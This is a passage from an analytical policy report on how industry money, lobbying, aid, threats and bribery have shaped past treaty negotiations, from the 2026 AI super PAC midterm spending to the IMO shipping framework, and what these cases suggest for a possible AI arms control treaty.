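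The threat of campaign spending deters officials who are already in office, and if the threat is credible, it rarely has to be carried out. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the current method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The group builds up a very large fund, punishes candidates who oppose the rules it prefers, and gives generously to allies in both parties.

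Such a threat is greatest for the first senators to support a treaty. Suppose a group can afford campaigns against three incumbents. A senator who sponsors a treaty alone can expect to be a target, but if 60 senators declare their support on the same day, each has a 5 per cent chance of being targeted. The most exposed are therefore the sponsor, the committee chair who schedules a hearing, and the respected specialist whose endorsement colleagues are waiting for. Six-year terms give senators some protection, since a senator who won in 2026 will not face another primary until 2032.

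Supplying information is a cheaper way for companies to gain influence. Legislators and treaty delegations have small staffs, and companies know their own products better than any ministry does. A lobbyist who provides a sound briefing, a cost estimate and a finished amendment saves an official weeks of work. Political scientists call this a legislative subsidy, because it mostly helps officials get more done when they already agree with the company.

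Small drafting choices in an AI treaty could matter a great deal. A limit on training computation needs a rule on whether to count computation used to generate training data or refine a finished model. A company that wrote the rule could word it to keep its own next model under the limit, and few legislators would notice. But the company might also help negotiators avoid a rule that nobody could apply.

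### Both sides' money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, both with money from the AI industry, opposed each other in the 2026 congressional elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

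Public First wants stricter safeguards. Scripps News reported that its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though a restricted gift can free other funds for campaigning. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the nonprofit for passing money to super PACs while most of its donors remain anonymous.

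| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Independent expenditures in federal filings | About $37 million | About $26 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8.2 million against him | $15.0 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 or 42 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals and the counts of winners come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's 48 races were still uncalled. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has since lost one of those races, in Mississippi, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, so the count of 41 winners can rise by at most one.

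Federal filings support much lower spending figures. They record independent expenditures, which pay for advertisements and mailings urging people to vote for or against a named candidate. Citation Needed counted $37.3 million of these for Leading the Future, across 50 races. For Public First, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* puts the figure at $18.49 million for the Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts it at $7.88 million for the Republican one. The rest of the two totals probably went on overheads, general advertising about AI, transfers to other committees and state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which these filings do not cover.

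The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that two of Leading the Future's committees had routed over 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). If so, the filings show how much the committees spent but not who finally received the money.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. In June he lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's side could claim the defeat of a prominent opponent, but Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so his loss does little to show that money decides elections. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,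 so Bores did not lose to an opponent of regulation.

The victory also created problems for the winners. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Public First's organisers told Axios that a backlash against this kind of spending was bringing them donations.

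Both networks spent far less after the primaries. Leading the Future had put $27.38 million into primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and it spent roughly another $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It took one large risk, spending about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

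### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won about 86 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent. Neither figure measures the effect of the money, because a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If a group supported 40 candidates who each had a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each had a 25 per cent chance, it could expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money had no effect. That is a win rate of about 85 per cent, almost the same as Leading the Future's.

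National swings distort the figures further. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* gives the share of each group's general-election spending that went to the winning side in races already decided. WinSenate, a Democratic group, scored 100 per cent on $281.5 million, while SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart, scored 3 per cent on $345.1 million. These scores mostly reflect a very good year for Democrats. Elon Musk gave $486 million, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*.

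A winning candidate may also disappoint the donors. Ben McAdams of Utah received over $1 million in support from Leading the Future and then called for "federal guardrails" on AI. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But a group that has helped a member of Congress can usually get a meeting, and a meeting is more useful to a group that wants to stop a bill than to one that wants to pass it. This is because a bill needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature, and its opponents only have to stop it at one of these stages.

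Deterrence is even harder to measure. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, as saying the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. If she is right, the effect would be bills that were never introduced and hearings that were never called, which researchers can't count. They could still look for indirect signs, such as whether members of Congress who faced a risky primary withdrew as sponsors of AI bills after June 2026 more often than members who were about to retire.

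By November, members of Congress may have feared voters more than donors. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated story in NDTV Profit. Jacquez works for a progressive advocacy group and has reason to hope so, but even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

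### What the midterms suggest about a treaty vote

None of these contests was about a treaty. The two networks disagree mainly over whether a single federal standard should override state laws, and both accept some safeguards, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. A candidate's view on that question is a poor guide to how they would vote on an agreement with China. A senator could want strict rules for American companies and still reject a treaty because nobody could verify Chinese compliance, while another who dislikes a patchwork of state laws could welcome one international standard.

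Most of the largest beneficiaries, and Bores, were running for the House of Representatives, which does not vote on treaties. If elected, they would have a say only on an executive agreement submitted to both houses or on a law to carry out a treaty.

Democrats will hold at least 55 Senate seats from January 2027. Even if all of them supported an AI treaty, it would need up to twelve Republican votes. If every senator votes, 34 can defeat a treaty, so a company that wants to block one has a much easier task than a company that wants it to pass, and could concentrate its money on a few undecided senators.

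The elections show that AI companies and their investors can raise tens of millions of dollars quickly, will spend it on races in both parties, and do not all want the same thing. They also suggest that a treaty's opponents could target its sponsor as a warning to other legislators, but it is unknown whether those legislators would then back down.

Donations in presidential politics may matter more than those in congressional races, because the president decides whether to negotiate at all. Some of the same donors have supported the president's party directly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. Late in the campaign, each gave $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC. Trump opposed international regulation of AI anyway, so these gifts do not explain his position,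 but donors who want him to keep it have reason to expect him to listen.

### The biological weapons protocol

The clearest arms control case of an industry objecting to inspections dates from 2001. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol, or supplementary agreement, that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, allow visits to some of them, and accept investigations when another party suspected a violation.

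On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft and that no rewording would change that. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. More than twenty years later the convention still had no inspection system.

Mahley said that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Drug companies were concerned about the business information. A company may have spent years developing a microbe it uses in production, and an inspector who left with a few cells could in principle grow more. Companies also feared that a visit would make the public think they were under suspicion. Their American trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits and wanted inspectors to come only to investigate specific allegations.

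The government also objected that the protocol would not catch cheats, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons and a small laboratory is easy to hide. It worried that visits would expose American defences against biological attack, and that the protocol would weaken export controls. These objections would have remained even if the drug companies had endorsed the draft.

Other evidence also suggests that trade secrets were not the deciding factor. European governments with large drug industries were willing to work from the draft, although their companies had voiced similar worries. In September 2001 journalists revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. Officials who knew about these projects had good reason to keep inspectors out, regardless of the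 companies' concerns. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general.

The industry probably influenced the draft more than its rejection. Bill Clinton publicly called for a new inspection system in 1998, but his negotiators resisted routine visits, partly on the companies' behalf. By 2001 the proposed visits were short, and the host would decide what visitors could see. These limits protected trade secrets but made violations harder to detect, and that difficulty became one of the main arguments against the protocol. Companies could weaken an AI treaty in the same way by winning protective clauses, without opposing the treaty itself.

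### The chemical industry and its treaty

American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors into private plants. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators for years before the treaty opened for signature in 1993. Companies opened their plants to trial inspections, which showed the companies and negotiators what inspectors did and did not need to see. The association then campaigned for ratification. When opponents in the Senate argued in 1997 that inspections would burden business and leak secrets, supporters could reply that the affected businesses wanted the treaty.

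The chemical industry had earlier opposed a ban on chemical weapons. After the First World War, the American Chemical Society joined the army's Chemical Warfare Service and veterans' groups in opposing the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. The Senate shelved the protocol in 1926, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

By the 1990s, large chemical companies no longer wanted to protect poison gas as a business, and being linked to it could only damage their reputation. They had also helped write the convention's rules. Most importantly, the convention required parties to stop trading certain chemicals with states that had not joined. The industry's trade association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the convention. Drug companies faced no comparable penalty if their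 governments rejected the biological weapons protocol.

### Which pattern AI companies resemble

Some AI developers now make public statements similar to the chemical industry's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Altman said he agreed. A company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone has a genuine commercial reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals.

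But the chemical companies endorsed a finished treaty with inspections, while these were calls for a general approach. OpenAI's president had also spent the previous year funding a network that campaigns against stricter rules. Companies that support regulation may also do so out of self-interest. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its own business. An established developer could gain from a limit that preserved the current ranking of developers or kept newcomers out.

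AI developers' commercial interests look more like those of the drug companies than those of the chemical industry. Training ever more powerful models is central to what AI developers sell, whereas poison gas was marginal to the chemical industry. A trained model is also like a production microbe, because anyone who steals a copy has the whole product. Developers would therefore have reason to resist intrusive inspections, even if they supported the limit itself, unless the treaty required inspections to protect trade secrets.

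Chip makers would most likely object to a cap on training because it would reduce demand for their most profitable products. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has already lobbied against limits on its exports to China. Inspections should worry chip makers less than lost sales, since inspectors could count chips without learning how to make them.

A trade clause like the one in the chemical weapons treaty could give AI chip makers a reason to support joining an AI treaty. If parties agreed not to buy AI chips from companies in states outside the treaty, a chip maker would lose foreign customers if its own government refused to join. The threat would be weaker than it was for chemicals because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Countries that stopped buying them would hold back their own AI industries and might well abandon the clause.

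Executives' essays are weak evidence of what their companies will do once a treaty is drafted. Negotiators would have much better reason to count on a company's support if it let outsiders do a trial inspection of a working data centre and a training run, as chemical companies did with their plants.

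## Inducements and threats from other governments

Governments also try to change one another's decisions on treaties, mostly by lawful means. They can offer aid, trade and technology on a scale that few companies can match, and they can threaten to withdraw them.

### When a state joins

A state that weighs only its own interests joins a treaty when

T + S − K > O + R − P

On the left, T is what the state gains from being a party, S is any side payment for joining, and K is the cost of complying. On the right, O is what the state would have if it stayed out and nobody tried to influence it, R is any reward for refusing, and P is any penalty for refusing. A threat to punish states that join counts as part of R, because a state that refuses avoids the punishment.

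A hypothetical small state with one large data centre is considering an AI arms control treaty. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year. Being a party is worth 30 to the state (T), mainly because the treaty keeps other countries from building dangerous systems. Staying out is worth 26 (O), because those countries' restraint would still protect it. Compliance costs 3 (K), so joining is worth 27 after costs, and without outside influence the state joins. An opponent of the treaty can reverse that choice by offering a road-building grant worth slightly more than 1 if the state refuses.

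Suppose the treaty needs 40 ratifications and 45 such states are ready to join. The opponent has to turn six of them, which costs a little over 6 in total. Defending the treaty is much more expensive. If the opponent has 30 to spend, or 5 on each of six states, and the supporters cannot tell which six it will approach, they have to raise the gain from joining to 5 in all 45 states. That takes a side payment of 4 to each, or 180 in total. With 60 willing states, the opponent would have to turn 21, and side payments totalling about 26 would be enough to defend the treaty against the same budget.

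A government that offers a state money to stay out of a treaty has to pay if the state accepts, whereas one that makes a threat has to act only if the state joins anyway. Threats therefore cost little if most states give in, but they become expensive if many states hold out together, since tariffs on fifty countries would also hurt importers in the country that imposed them.

The condition assumes that a state is a single decision-maker, which is rarely true. A grant that pleases a finance minister may not benefit the delegate who casts the vote, and a threat to cancel that delegate's visa may matter greatly to the delegate but hardly affect the state.

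### Aid and votes on the Security Council

Ten of the fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council serve two-year terms and then have to leave. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this turnover to look for vote buying. They compared the aid a developing country received while on the council with the aid it received in other years, adjusting for worldwide and regional trends. Their data on American aid run from 1946 to 2001.

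On average, American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it held a seat, with a margin of error running from about zero to an increase of roughly 150 per cent. For a country receiving the sample average of $26 million a year, in 1996 prices, a 59 per cent rise is about $16 million.

The increase in aid depended on how much the council's decisions mattered. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the United Nations and the Security Council. In the years with the least coverage, members received essentially no extra aid from the United States. In the years with the most, their American aid rose by nearly 170 per cent, or by about 110 per cent in a smaller sample after accounting for national income.

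Council members might receive more aid for reasons other than inducement. A seat could draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country that is becoming more prominent could win both a seat and more aid. The timing counts against both explanations. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, stayed high during the term and then fell almost to its old level, although the country presumably still needed aid. Countries also start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't arrange to be on the council during a crisis.

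Development aid from UN agencies followed a similar but weaker pattern. It rose by 8 per cent on average, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and by 53 per cent in the most newsworthy years. UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great influence, seems to account for the effect.

Kuziemko and Werker provide good evidence that donors pay more to countries whose votes are temporarily valuable. Their evidence that the money changes votes is weaker, because they measured how much aid countries received and not how those countries voted. The United States may have rewarded governments that already agreed with it. They cite a calculation that gives each temporary member of the Security Council less than 0.2 per cent of the voting power, compared with 19.6 per cent for each of the five permanent members, who can veto resolutions. Donors who paid for such weak votes may have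 wanted the legitimacy of a large majority.

A later working paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, used council members' voting records from 1960 to 2015. It argues that the United States rewards friendly countries openly with its own aid, but uses International Monetary Fund loans to reward countries that American voters distrust. If so, researchers who look only at aid budgets will miss some of the inducements, as would researchers who studied payments for votes on an AI treaty in the same way.

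### Japanese aid and the whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and its members can lift the ban only by a three-quarters majority. Any state may join, even if it has never hunted whales. From the 1990s, several small Caribbean, Pacific and West African states joined, and most of them voted with Japan, which wanted the ban lifted. In 2006 this group passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the ban was no longer necessary. The vote was far short of the three-quarters needed to lift the ban, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

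Two statistical studies, Miller and Dolšak's *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007) and Strand and Tuman's *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (2012), found that Japanese aid to countries was positively correlated with their support for Japan in the International Whaling Commission.

It is harder to say whether Japan's aid led to votes in the whaling commission or followed from them. Japan has denied buying votes and points out that it also gives aid to countries that oppose whaling. Many of the small states depend on fishing, so they may have welcomed Japanese money for harbours while sincerely believing that countries should be free to harvest the sea. Security Council terms provide a cleaner test because they end on a fixed date, whereas a government chooses when to join the whaling commission and may do so just as its relations with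 Japan are improving for other reasons.

Dominica's environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in 2000 to protest his government's vote with Japan, which he attributed to Japanese aid. The following year a senior Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told an Australian broadcaster that aid was one of Japan's tools for winning support. His ministry disowned the remark. These statements make it likely that aid influenced some votes, but they don't show how many of the 33 it won.

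If an AI treaty body is open to every state and gives each member one vote, a government that dislikes the rules can recruit new members with no direct interest in AI and help cover their expenses.

### Payments that brought states in

Side payments can also make a treaty possible. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India at first declined to join, reasonably arguing that richer countries had caused most of the damage and that substitutes would cost more. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations is now a party.

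The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory. In the participation condition, this brings S close to K, so a developing country loses little by joining. Donors pay for particular projects, which makes it harder for a government to take the money and do nothing. The protocol also encouraged countries to join by restricting trade with those outside it and giving developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

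Even this fund could not guarantee compliance. China had officially ended production of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, with the fund's support. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Air monitoring stations could detect this violation, but an illegal AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

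Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections can expect help with nuclear power, medicine and research. It is unclear whether this help persuaded states to join. Most had no serious plan to build a bomb, and many cared more about whether their neighbours would build one or whether the United States or the Soviet Union would protect them.

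Civilian nuclear help has also contributed to weapons programmes. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. India never joined the NPT, so the test broke no treaty obligation, but the suppliers considered it a breach of India's assurances to them. Fuhrmann's cross-national study *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that states which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Critics reply that governments already considering a bomb have more reason to seek such help, and that the great majority of recipients never tried to build one.

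An inducement is also weaker if states can get it without joining. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries exempted India from their rule against selling to states that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. They had strategic and commercial reasons, but the exemption gave India much of what the NPT offers its members without requiring it to give up its weapons.

### Chips, computing time and shared benefits

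A similar bargain is possible for AI. States that accept limits on training could receive chips, time on other countries' data centres, or the use of advanced models for medicine, science and public services. Compute suits this purpose because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a description that Scholefield and colleagues quote from earlier research. Excludability matters most here because it means a supplier can give chips to members and withhold them from everyone else.

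Governments already make concessions to get AI chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after G42 had undertaken to cut ties with Chinese suppliers, as American officials had urged. The following year the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates also had commercial reasons for the arrangement, so it doesn't show what a government would give up for chips alone.

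How much an AI treaty would have to offer states to join depends partly on how much training computation a model can use before the treaty regulates it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A threshold of 10²⁵ would affect only a few companies, so most states would have almost no compliance costs to offset, but one of 10²¹ would affect many universities and smaller firms, and far more governments would want something in return.

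Several of the proposals would give members a share in an international laboratory, the only place allowed to train models above a certain size. If the laboratory worked, states with no AI industry would have a reason to join, because they would gain access to systems they could never build themselves. The United States would give up its lead, however, so the same offer could deter it from joining.

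Some kinds of benefit would be more useful than others to a state that later broke the agreement. Suppose a member receives 50,000 chips a year and leaves after four years. It loses future deliveries but keeps 200,000 chips, which it can use to train the models that the treaty restricts. Each delivery therefore raises O, the value of being outside the treaty in the participation condition, and weakens the member's reason to stay. Remote access to a data centre abroad avoids this problem because the host can end it on the day a member withdraws. A copy of a powerful model is the riskiest benefit to provide, since nobody can take it back. Medicines or weather forecasts produced with AI would add little to a defector's ability to train models.

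Recipients have reason to prefer the riskier forms. If a hospital system or ministry runs on a foreign data centre, the host could switch it off during an unrelated dispute. A government that fears this will place much less value on an offer of remote access, or ask for several hosts so that no single state can cut it off. Delivering chips more slowly is a compromise, because chips become outdated within a few years and the stock of a member that leaves would lose value.

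A larger difficulty is that the United States, which would be the natural supplier of inducements because it dominates the design of advanced chips, is also one of the states most likely to refuse to join an AI treaty. If it refused, the treaty's supporters would have little compute of their own to offer, and the US government could use chips to reward other governments for staying out.

### Immunity from the International Criminal Court

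The best-studied campaign of threats against a treaty concerned the International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002 and can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States feared politically motivated prosecutions of its soldiers and officials, so it asked governments around the world to sign agreements not to hand Americans over to the court. Under a 2002 American law, countries that had joined the court and refused to sign could lose American military aid. NATO members and some other allies were exempt.

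In July 2003 the Bush administration suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not signed agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. More than 100 governments eventually signed, and over 50 publicly refused. The threats had less effect than one might infer from the number of signatures, because many signatories had not joined the court and gave up nothing by signing.

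Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examined which governments resisted. For members of the court, unlike states that had never joined, signing arguably broke a promise they had just made. Kelley found that members with a strong rule of law at home were more likely to refuse, even after accounting for their ties to the United States, and that governments which had supported a strong court during the original negotiations also tended to refuse. She concludes that some governments value keeping their commitments for its own sake, in addition to whatever they gain from a treaty.

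States with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer, and rich states can more easily do without military aid. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it. Still, some of the states that refused were poor or had real aid at stake. The European Union was also pressing countries that hoped to join it not to sign, so a small state caught between two powers may have been choosing which of them to offend.

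The threats also harmed US interests. American commanders complained that cutting off training for foreign officers damaged relationships and made it easier for China to gain influence. Congress relaxed the restrictions in 2006 and repealed the remaining limits on military aid in 2008.

Kelley's result gives supporters of an AI treaty a reason to seek early ratification from states whose courts and parliaments take legal commitments seriously. Once such a state has ratified, its lawyers and judges make it harder for a minister to give in to a foreign threat. The result is less relevant before ratification, because the state does not yet have a commitment to break.

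### The removal of José Bustani

Governments can also pressure the official who runs a treaty's inspections. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states reappointed him unanimously in 2000. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he resign, accusing him of financial mismanagement and of acting without consulting members.

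Bustani said he was removed because he had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was building a case for war. American officials denied that this was the reason. The two explanations are compatible, because a government can have real complaints about a manager and also dislike his policy.

The United States provided over a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and delegates feared that it would withhold the money. A first attempt to remove the director-general, José Bustani, fell short of the required two-thirds in the smaller executive council. At a special conference of all members in April 2002, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The two-thirds requirement excluded abstentions, so Bustani lost by a wide margin even though fewer than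 half of the participating states had voted to dismiss him. He would have stayed if 18 of the abstaining states had voted against his dismissal.

In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It held that the independence of international officials would mean little if member states could remove them at will, and it awarded him compensation. The ruling came after the OPCW had replaced him and after the invasion of Iraq.

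An international agency that audits AI models would be vulnerable to the same tactic. Its director could displease a major power by ordering an inspection at a bad time. If that power paid a large share of the agency's budget, other members might agree to remove the director rather than lose the funding.

### Threats over the shipping framework

In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. The vote was 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. Charges would start at $100 a tonne and rise to $380 for the worst performers. The proceeds would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. Members still had to adopt the plan formally at a meeting in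 October.

The United States had walked out of the April talks. In August, four members of Trump's cabinet said in a joint statement that the country would not accept any environmental agreement that unduly burdened it or harmed its people (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). Any government is entitled to make such a claim about its national interest. The case was unusual because the United States also tried to change other countries' votes.

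On 10 October, a week before the vote, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned that states backing the framework could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees or visa restrictions on ships' crews (The Maritime Executive, *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*, 2025). A State Department spokesperson told Marine Link that the government was "actively exploring and preparing to act on" such measures.

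Private warnings went further, according to nine anonymous American, European and developing-country diplomats interviewed by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore in American ports. They told Caribbean diplomats that the United States might bar them from entering. Rubio telephoned several governments himself. European negotiators also received personal threats, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, which drew on eight envoys, officials and observers.

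The White House, the State Department and the Energy Department denied that anyone had made personal threats or intimidated diplomats, but did not deny working to defeat the plan. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. A senior State Department official said that cooperation with Saudi Arabia had made it easier for governments that had their own doubts to oppose the framework.

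On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year. S&P Global reported that the motion needed 54 votes and passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. It would have failed if four of its supporters or eight of the abstaining states had voted against it.

Only 49 states voted against the delay in October, so at least 14 of the 63 that had approved the plan in April did not vote to defend it. The timing suggests American pressure, because the threats were new while the framework had barely changed in six months. But China and India also switched to supporting a delay, and Washington cannot easily coerce either of them. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained.

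Several governments had concerns unrelated to the United States. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they did not know how the new fund would distribute its money. Dominica's ambassador, Benoit Bardouille, feared that higher shipping costs would raise prices in Caribbean countries that import much of what they consume. Tristan Smith of University College London, who supports decarbonisation, called such concerns "very legitimate". His research group estimated that the framework could raise transport costs by about 5 per cent in 2028 and by at least 20 per cent by 2035.

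The motion to delay also let hesitant governments avoid American penalties without rejecting the framework, and tell their own publics that they only wanted more time. Four votes would have changed the result, so the threats were probably decisive, but proving this would require knowing how particular governments would have voted without them.

### What happened to the framework in 2026

The postponement was supposed to give members a year to agree. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, arguing that it would promote expensive and scarce fuels, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The plan was unchanged after a meeting in April and May, but members could now propose amendments to it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other oil producers insisted that any plan be based on consensus.

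The organisers had reserved 4 December 2026 for the postponed vote on the Net-Zero Framework. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that on 30 November the IMO extended its regular committee meeting to cover that day, leaving no session in which members could adopt the framework. Some delegations had also begun to argue that the existing shipping treaty did not allow compulsory payments.

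Members left London with a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes. The framework had two levels of emissions target, with different charges for missing each. The new text starts with one level, to split into two at an unspecified date, and leaves the numbers open. It would also let shipping companies that missed their targets invest in green projects and keep the returns instead of paying into the common fund, an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

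The earliest date for the measures has slipped from 2027 to 2029. Members could approve the alternative text in April 2027 and adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, but nobody knows whether it has a majority. The United States proposes a voluntary reward scheme instead, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*.

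Most countries still backed the framework's main elements in December, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), and Carbon Brief lists China among the supporters. But the opponents had gained a year to reopen settled questions, and the supporters began to give up parts of the plan to get an agreement.

An AI treaty would be open to the same tactic if a body with nearly universal membership had to adopt it. A small group of states negotiating among themselves could avoid such a vote, though they would still need the main AI powers to join. The shipping framework also depended on a single vote scheduled in advance, which let the United States concentrate its calls and warnings in a few weeks. If governments ratified an AI treaty at different times over several years, an opponent would have to keep up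 the pressure for much longer.

### Pressure in AI negotiations

There is little public evidence of comparable threats in talks on AI. The hardest argument in the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention was over whether it should cover private companies. The United States, an observer, wanted binding obligations for public authorities only, with each state free to decide about companies. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies as well. The compromise leaves the choice to each party.

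Washington had leverage because it might not sign, and other delegations weakened the text partly to keep it involved, which is ordinary bargaining. No public account appears to describe a government threatening tariffs, visa bans or aid cuts over the convention, or paying another government to sign or stay out. The lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because diplomats may not report threats, and those who described the shipping threats to journalists insisted on anonymity. But the convention requires so little that few governments would have had reason to threaten anyone over it.

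The closest precedent is a threat over national laws. In August 2025 Trump threatened higher tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. He could make the same threat to states about to join an AI treaty, many of which would have no other source of advanced chips. Tariffs were also on the agenda when he and Xi discussed AI in 2026, but nothing published shows that either side traded a concession on one for a concession on the other.

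## Bribery, private interests and attempts to recruit gatekeepers

The aid, tariffs and trade clauses described so far act mainly on governments. An outsider can instead approach the one official who must approve a step, and offer a personal benefit or threaten a personal loss. This can be much cheaper, because officials on ordinary salaries decide on chip shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A bribe large enough to change an official's life may be trivial to the company or government offering it.

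### Ways to influence an official

A bribe is a benefit given in exchange for an official decision, and prosecutors must prove the exchange. American federal law defines bribery narrowly. In 2016 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia who had accepted over $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman. The court held that arranging a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not by itself an "official act". Someone who pays an American official only for introductions may therefore not be committing federal bribery.

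Officials have a conflict of interest whenever they decide matters that affect their own money, even if no one has bribed them and the money does not change their decision. Because motive is hard to prove, the law usually forbids them from taking part. The main American criminal statute covers the financial interests of the official, a spouse, minor children and a prospective employer. It does not cover adult children, and it exempts the president.

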